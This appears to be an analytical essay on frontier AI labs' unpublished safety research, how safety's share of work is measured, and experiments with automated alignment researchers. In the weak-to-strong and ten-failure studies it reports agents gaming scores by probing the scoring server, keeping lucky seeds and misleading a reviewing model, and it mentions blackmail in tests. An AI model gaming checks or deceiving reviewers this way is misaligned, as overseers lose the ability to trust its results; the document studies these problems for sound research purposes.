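*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, collects accounts from current and former employees of the leading developers. It says with confidence that these companies keep some safety research to themselves, but with much less confidence why they do so.

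Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should release more. He said that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). He said fewer worked on theoretical risks such as models that seek power.

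Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company publishes most of its research relevant to extinction risk. He said the unpublished work was mainly on practical risks, and that there wasn't much extinction-risk research to publish. The two accounts are consistent. If most safety staff work on practical risks and seldom write papers, most safety work is unpublished even if nearly all the research on extinction risk is published. Gao thought the company valued putting safeguards into products more than writing papers about them.

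Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to extinction risk. Gao said he had not, but warned that he was unusually willing to ignore incentives against publishing and that colleagues might have a harder time. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had come to require more steps, and that it was much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. But another former employee said the Superalignment team, since disbanded, had been mostly free to publish.

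Anthropic's staff gave a more favourable account. In late 2023 a prominent employee said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A lead researcher said in 2025 that people were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it. If teams skip papers that seem not worth the effort, small, inconclusive and failed studies are the most likely to stay private.

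These recollections come from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and can't establish what proportion of the work stays private. Newer evidence is also mixed. Finke (2026) writes in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind, which delays some papers by six months, seem to have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. But a commenter on his post says many developers are still good about publishing safety work, even when it is commercially useful, and rarely share anything that would improve frontier models.

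Anthropic's treatment of two METR reports suggests that it too guards information about capabilities more closely than information about safety. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of what the company had written internally about the danger of its models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes in response to its feedback. Two weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research. However, the first review drew only on the internal risk report, while the team that wrote the second had seen far more, so the first probably contained fewer secrets to remove.

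### Attempts to measure safety's share

Finke tried to measure how much of developers' published research is about safety. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if the estimated probability for safety was above 50%, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share changed over time.

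Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The companies' 90 per cent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke doubts that the measure is closely related to the question he cares about, because a title reveals little about the work and a short blog post counts as much as a year-long project.

Readers also pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched. They added that DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which lowers safety's share of its papers. Finke said he would probably need to do a second version.

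The most serious objection, which applies to any count of papers, is that developers publish hardly any of their work on the capabilities of frontier models, so publications can't show how a company divides its effort. Suppose a company finishes 200 projects in a year, 20 on safety and 180 on capabilities, and publishes 10 of each, leaving 10 safety projects and 170 capabilities projects unpublished. Safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its work. If the company does the same work the next year and publishes as many safety papers but only five capabilities papers, safety's share of its publications rises to two thirds without any additional safety research. This could explain at least part of OpenAI's apparent improvement.

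*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 9,439 generative AI papers from leading companies and universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them, about 12 per cent, as work on safety and reliability. The sample has the same limitation, and the percentage is for companies and universities combined.

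Computation is a better measure in one respect, because it includes unpublished work. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how they allocate their computation. Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research and development computation went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

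Anthropic added that safety research usually needs much less computation than training frontier models does, so 6 per cent does not represent its whole effort. This is a reasonable caveat, and its effect could be large. If each capabilities researcher uses k times as much computation as each safety researcher, safety's share of the researchers is

6k / (6k + 94)

This gives 6 per cent if everyone uses the same amount, 24 per cent if capabilities researchers use five times as much, and 39 per cent if they use ten times as much. A direct count of staff would make these estimates unnecessary, but French-Owen says only that a "large number" of people at OpenAI worked on safety. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since one big training run could change the percentages.

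The figure also depends on what counts as safety. Training on human feedback began as a way to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots into a profitable product. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers count computation as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This would lower the safety share of a company that had been counting such projects as safety research. They would also have each company describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computation each used, so that readers could judge the classification.

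They want an outside auditor to check the figures, and think extra precautions could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That might be accurate enough to confirm that a company had greatly reduced its capabilities research. But if the error is 6 per cent of all the company's computation, it would be larger than all the computation Anthropic used for safety research in that week.

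No outsider has checked Anthropic's estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computation between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped this part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The work could have verified one of the few public numbers on the subject. Anthropic says it plans to give several outside organisations access to its systems and data, and that they will monitor measurements such as this one.

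### How much inside access could add

Even an exact figure for safety's share of the work would not show how much an agent gains from inside access, because the agent already knows much of what is public. If all findings were equally useful, its stock of knowledge would grow by a factor of

(public + private) / public = 1 + private / public

With invented numbers of findings, the result could go either way:

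| | Public | Private | Total with inside access | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Safety, if developers publish most of it | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1.2 times |
| Safety, if developers keep most of it | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3 times |

In the last row, the company has only a fifth as many private findings about safety as about capabilities, yet its safety agents gain proportionally more from them. Even a few private findings can help a lot in a field where little has been published.

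French-Owen's remark that most of OpenAI's safety work is unpublished doesn't by itself support the last row, because he was describing one company's output, while public research comes from many organisations. Suppose OpenAI has done 30 studies on a subject and published ten. If universities and other companies have published another 90, there are 100 public studies and 20 private ones, so inside access adds only a fifth to what is public. The same correction applies to capabilities, where other developers also publish a good deal.

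It matters most for subjects that outsiders can study. University researchers can use open-weight models to test ways of making models honest, and publish the results. The evidence favours something like 10 and 2 for this kind of research, especially research on extinction risk, because Gao says OpenAI publishes most of what it does and Anthropic's staff describe considerable freedom.

Outsiders can't produce incident records from inside a frontier developer, or find out why its engineers rebuilt a safeguard. Very little has been published on these subjects, while one company may have tens of thousands of records. The case of 10 and 20 is therefore more plausible here and may even be too low, although a thousand records of agents making the same harmless mistake amount to about one finding.

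Nobody has published the figures needed to combine these two parts into one ratio for safety as a whole. The ratio would also depend on how much weight each part deserves. Someone worried about a model that deceives its developers would give a good study of deception more weight than 500 reports of blocked requests, unless one of those reports showed a model deceiving someone.

Some knowledge, such as training records, is useful for both safety and capabilities, which brings their ratios closer together. Suppose a tenth of all capabilities findings, public and private, are also useful for safety. That adds ten public and ten private findings to the safety stock. A stock of 10 public and 2 private findings becomes 20 and 12, so inside access multiplies it by 1.6 instead of 1.2. A stock of 10 and 20 becomes 20 and 30, and the factor falls from 3 to 2.5. A safety agent that could read only the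 safety team's files would miss these shared findings.

### Should developers share more?

If developers hold useful unpublished safety research, they could reduce risk by releasing it. *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial reasons, and suggests several motives. A company may want customers to see it as the only safe developer, or to comply with a future law sooner than its rivals. It may also prefer not to publicise a problem it hasn't solved. The most worrying possibility is that it has found a remedy, considers it too expensive to use, and keeps quiet so that nobody asks why the remedy isn't in use.

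Withholding safety research would have serious drawbacks. A rival might release a model that the withheld method would have made safer, and several companies might spend months on the same study. Outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing, so they may repeat a company's work or neglect an obvious subject because they assume companies have covered it.

The post documents no case of an AI company withholding safety research for one of these motives. Its closest evidence is a set of interviews, published by Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025, in which people in the self-driving car industry said their companies were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But a self-driving car company can't sell its cars until it has shown that they are safe, so safety knowledge is a large part of what it sells. Language model developers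 have not faced the same requirement.

One commenter doubts that companies have much commercial reason to keep research on catastrophic risk secret. Each customer bears only a tiny part of that risk, so will not pay a developer much extra to reduce it. The post's author replied that everyday reliability and catastrophic risk are hard to separate. An agent that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money, and the diversion may also be a sign of something much more dangerous. A method that prevents this would be worth keeping from competitors. The reply is convincing for research on agents, but less so for work on dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

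Companies also withhold research for reasons other than hoarding. The simplest is the effort of writing it up, which the author thinks probably explains most of the unpublished safety work. A paper takes weeks to write, and a series of small engineering improvements may not seem worth one even if together they matter a lot. Companies could still release rough notes, and the author suggests publishing early and uncertain results on blogs, which some groups already have.

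Dual use is a harder problem because much safety research can also make models more capable, as training on human feedback did. Another commenter gives the example of scalable oversight, which develops ways for people to supervise models on work too difficult for them to check directly. A company that published a good method would help its rivals train better models. The author accepts that some of this research should stay private, but notes that the company then keeps the capability gains for itself. Outsiders again can't tell whether the company is withholding research out of caution or self-interest.

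Companies also worry about misuse. If a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses, discovers a reliable way past a released model's safeguards, publishing the method would help criminals. This justifies withholding the method, at least until the company has fixed the flaw. The risk of misuse is a weaker reason for withholding the fact that a type of safeguard failed, which other developers could use to check their own.

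A less familiar argument for withholding findings concerns training data. The researcher Alex Turner has warned that models may become more likely to misbehave if they are trained on many texts in which AI systems do so, an effect he calls "self-fulfilling misalignment". A developer that withheld its findings could avoid adding to these texts, but Turner doesn't recommend this because he doubts that a little self-censorship would matter among trillions of tokens. Developers can also filter the texts out of their training data.

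Developers can also get bad press for publishing safety results. When Anthropic reported that Claude had attempted blackmail in tests, many news articles condemned the model, and a commenter on the post thought the company had suffered for being the only one to publish such results. Other developers may have concluded that it was safer not to publish such findings.

Companies can also share research with one another without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up in 2023, exists partly for this purpose. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in dangerous capabilities, including models' ability to act autonomously. Sharing privately avoids several of the problems with publishing. It keeps details of weaknesses away from criminals,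 adds nothing to public training data, and creates less bad publicity, so company lawyers may be more willing to approve it. It does not solve the problem of dual use, because the other members are the competitors who would benefit.

The agreement also seems to leave out what safety researchers would most want, which is information about how to fix problems. The post concludes from the public description that the agreement covers only warnings. A member might therefore learn that a rival's model had tried to get around its restrictions, but not which training had stopped this behavior or which attempted fixes had failed.

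The full text of the agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how binding it is. One commenter said that some industry bodies have real power while others are an easy way to get good publicity, and asked how many people the Forum employs, what its budget is, and what its workshops have achieved. The author conceded that these questions needed answers before anyone recommended supporting it. Even if the Forum works well, what its members share will reach only their own staff and any in-house agents they allow to read it. University researchers and developers outside the Forum would still have to rely on what the companies publish.

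## Do in-house agents make as much use of safety knowledge?

Access to a company's safety records will improve an agent's research only if the agent can tell what they imply for its next experiment. This is easy when a record gives scores for two methods, and much harder when it describes a disagreement between two senior researchers about whether a model had lied. In Anthropic's published experiments, agents did very well at safety research that had a clear score. But those agents had hardly any internal knowledge, so the results are weak evidence of how much that knowledge helps.

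### Shared code and tools

Safety and capabilities researchers at the same company use much of the same software. A team training a model to stop flattering users and a team training it to write better code both have to load the model onto many chips, feed it examples, save checkpoints and run tests. Their training methods also overlap. When a model learns from judgements of which answer is better, the algorithm is the same whether "better" means more honest or more useful. An agent that can explain why jobs run out of memory on the company's machines can help either team.

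OpenAI wrote in September that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher" (alignment is the part of safety research on making a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend). OpenAI's figures can't be used to test this, because the company sorted its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, none of which separates safety work from capabilities work.

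Even if capabilities and safety teams used identical software, they might depend on it to different degrees. If inside access halved the time researchers spend on code and machines and changed nothing else, a ten-hour capabilities task with eight hours of such work would take six hours, making the researcher 1.67 times as fast. A ten-hour safety task might include only five hours of such work, with the rest spent reading transcripts and arguing about what they mean. That task would take 7.5 hours, making the researcher only 1.33 times as fast.

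Nobody has published the real proportions, and they probably vary a lot within safety research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research (running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work on making a particular model more aligned. He considers empirical research the most obvious fit for current agents. Shared infrastructure should help with experiments and direct work about as much as it helps with capabilities work, but would do little for conceptual research.

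### Scores and judgements

In-house agents may make less use of safety knowledge than of capabilities knowledge because safety research gives less clear feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree, and argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment. A capabilities team trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, changes the recipe and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but can't safely give it that chance. The team has to test something else, such as honesty in artificial situations, and then judge what the result implies about the real danger.

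An agent could sort a thousand entries of the form "this change improved compute efficiency by 8 per cent" and start with the largest gains. Safety results would be harder to rank this way. If a model's recorded rate of deception fell from 12 to 3 per cent, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. The agent would have to investigate which happened, and might not realise that it needs to.

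A large number of safety records can also give false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Ten independent results would multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the results depend so completely on the theory that they would always come out the same way, all ten only double the odds. An agent with inside access would find more such papers and could become much more confident without being any better informed.

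Interpreting capabilities records takes judgement too. A method that did well in a small run may be useless in a large one, as the K2 Team's projections for its data mixes suggested. But a developer will find out when it trains the larger model, and the mistake will cost it money. If it wrongly concludes that a model is safe, it may not find out until the model has done serious damage.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

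### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision, a problem with an unusually clear score, for its best-known test of agents as safety researchers. The task is to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, many of them wrong, and try to make it perform as well as it would have with correct labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

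Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used an open-weight model with half a billion weights as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. They measured the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 70 per cent has a PGR of 0.5.

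The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours in total), at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, and shared their findings and code with one another. Each had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline, but still far below 0.97.

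The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit and so tune their methods to the test questions. Performance on new tasks is better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 at checking mathematics and 0.47 at checking code, still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

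The agents also gamed the measure in several ways:

- They worked out correct answers from the scoring server. An agent can change one prediction, leave the rest alone and resubmit. If the score rises, the new answer is right. The agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
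- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and ignored the teacher altogether.
- On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the result.

Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them. If a company saved only the scores, later agents would see those entries recorded as successes.

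The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had a PGR of 0.78 in the original setting, where another method had reached 0.93. The method uses the strong model's own leanings to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. On the production data, those leanings were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the leanings badly, because they asked the model to choose A or B without letting it reason first. One trial of one method is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail in production, but it shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee an improvement there.

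The agents had almost no internal material. They received general functions for training and running models, the code for the researchers' baselines and some background on training. The models and datasets were public, and Anthropic has since released the code. One baseline used a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own base models. That prompt may be the only unpublished know-how the agents had.

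The agents did build up records of their own. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of sharing findings between agents, and the best was to copy everything into each agent's workspace, which let the agents browse and find results they would not have thought to search for. This comes from development runs, not a full-scale test, but it suggests that agents can use the records of earlier safety experiments, at least when each record includes a score and working code.

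### Ten alignment failures and an unreleased Claude

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended this work to ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one problem at a time, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each method they tried. Chen and colleagues usually scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark showed no improvement.

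Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten problems, their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours writing proposals for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who could not test or revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts.

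Starting the agents from a human proposal did not improve their results. Since these proposals came without any test results, a memo that suggests an idea may be worth less to an agent than a record of what happened when somebody tried it. Chen and colleagues also took away some of the agents' sources of information in single runs on sycophancy:

| What the agents could use | Share of the safety gap closed |
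|---|---|
| Shared findings, internet and literature review | 23.3% |
| Internet and literature review, but no shared findings | 17.1% |
| Shared findings and literature review, but no internet | 29.4% |
| Shared findings only | 20.7% |

Records of other agents' results and a review of published research both seem to help. But Chen and colleagues warn that the differences between repeated runs under the same conditions are larger than these gains. Losing internet access is also unlikely to have improved the result by six points.

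The study also supports the feedback argument. When a team worked against only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark for the same problem and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a third. On a jailbreak benchmark, methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for making models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 28.6 per cent. A safety record can therefore include a high score for a change that made the model less useful.

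Some of the agents' tools came from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. In the main sycophancy run, 74 per cent of the methods used activation steering, typically to push the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with sycophancy. The agents used steering to raise a score, which is easier than explaining how a model works.

In one trial, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 agents to improve an unreleased early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agents could create training examples but not change the training method. In about 60 hours they tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment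 training, closed 72 per cent.

The winning solution used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million, which outsiders would not otherwise know. But the two procedures had different aims. The agents picked their best result using the same audit whose results Anthropic reports, while production training must also address behaviour outside the ten problems. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

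A monitor found cheating in 39 (2.4 per cent) of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but a few tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals.

### Safety researchers inside and outside the companies

Outsiders can do much of this work. Anthropic has released the software from both studies, and anyone can pay to use a leading model as the agent. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol repair a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 after someone had removed its safety training. The agent had one chip for 12 hours and 338 practice questions, with another 337 held back for the final test. Skye and Eam took the idea from Anvil, a system in which Claude searches for jailbreaks in Anthropic's own models and designs better safeguards.

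Anthropic has far more computing power, but that may not matter much for experiments of this size. In one of its larger runs, twelve agents with eight chips each spent a week improving an open-weight model with 72 billion weights. This took 12 × 8 × 24 × 7 = 16,128 chip-hours, over 1,300 times as many as Skye and Eam used. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, an outside group could rent the chips for about $48,000, a lot for two people but not for a well-funded laboratory.

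OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of an unreleased model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It used what it learned from these failures to build new tests and to monitor whole sessions, then restored limited access. Outsiders could not have found these failures because they could not use the model, even if they were willing to pay. The episode is good evidence that internal experience matters for safety, regardless of whether people or agents used it to build the tests.

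| | Inside a developer | Outside | Does it help safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | OpenAI found failures that its tests had missed | No access before release | Yes, for new kinds of failure |
| Training checkpoints | Chen and colleagues used an early Opus 4.8 | Only those that developers publish | Probably; one trial |
| Computation | 16,128 chip-hours in one run | 12 in Skye and Eam's | Less when tests are short |
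| Internal documents | Staff and some agents can read them | Only what leaks or reaches print | No direct test |

An outside group could have run the weak-to-strong experiment and reached 0.97, but only Anthropic could find out that one of the methods did not improve Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic published this result. If other developers have similar results that they haven't published, their agents can avoid methods that outsiders still consider promising.

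### Does inside access favour capabilities?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Relative to what is already public, a developer's records add more about capabilities than about safety.
2. Agents make better use of records that include a reliable score.
3. Capabilities records include one more often than safety records do.
4. Shared code and tools do not make up for the difference.

If all four are true, inside access should speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

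The claim about what the records add has mixed support, because even a few unpublished safety findings can add a lot where little has been published.

The evidence that scores help agents use records is indirect. Agents did very well when they could see scores, and human proposals without results did not help them. But nobody has tested agents on otherwise similar records with and without scores.

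Nobody has published a count of how many records of each kind include a reliable score. The reasoning of Bowkis and colleagues makes the third premise likely, and results from individual benchmarks show how easily a safety score can mislead. A developer could check by drawing 200 records at random from each field and having two researchers judge independently whether each score measures what the team cared about.

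The speed of testing also matters. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked for days. If every test took two days, five agents working in parallel would need 60 days to run 150 tests. Capabilities researchers face the same problem with methods that work only in very large runs, so slow tests do not always put safety at a disadvantage.

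No evidence supports or contradicts the premise about shared tools. OpenAI could begin to test it by splitting its six phases of work into safety and capabilities. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI is automating one faster than the other, and suggest starting with evaluations and staff surveys because randomised trials take much more effort.

The argument is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is more convincing for some kinds of safety research than others. Agents studying whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals can easily misread the records, and more records could make them overconfident. On familiar problems with several good benchmarks, agents already do well without internal documents, and there is no obvious reason why such documents would help them less than they help agents working on capabilities.

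Developers can also give more of their agents' safety tasks a usable score. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) complains that companies focus on automating capabilities tasks that have a numerical score, and asks the safety community to build more benchmarks of its own. He accepts that people would still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

For work that is hard to score, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and intermediate documents from a completed project and comparing how well agents and people continue it. Outsiders have few such files, but a frontier developer could use its own from both fields. By including projects whose first conclusions turned out to be wrong, it could see whether its agents repeat those mistakes. The two-by-two experiment with and without documents would not show this by itself.
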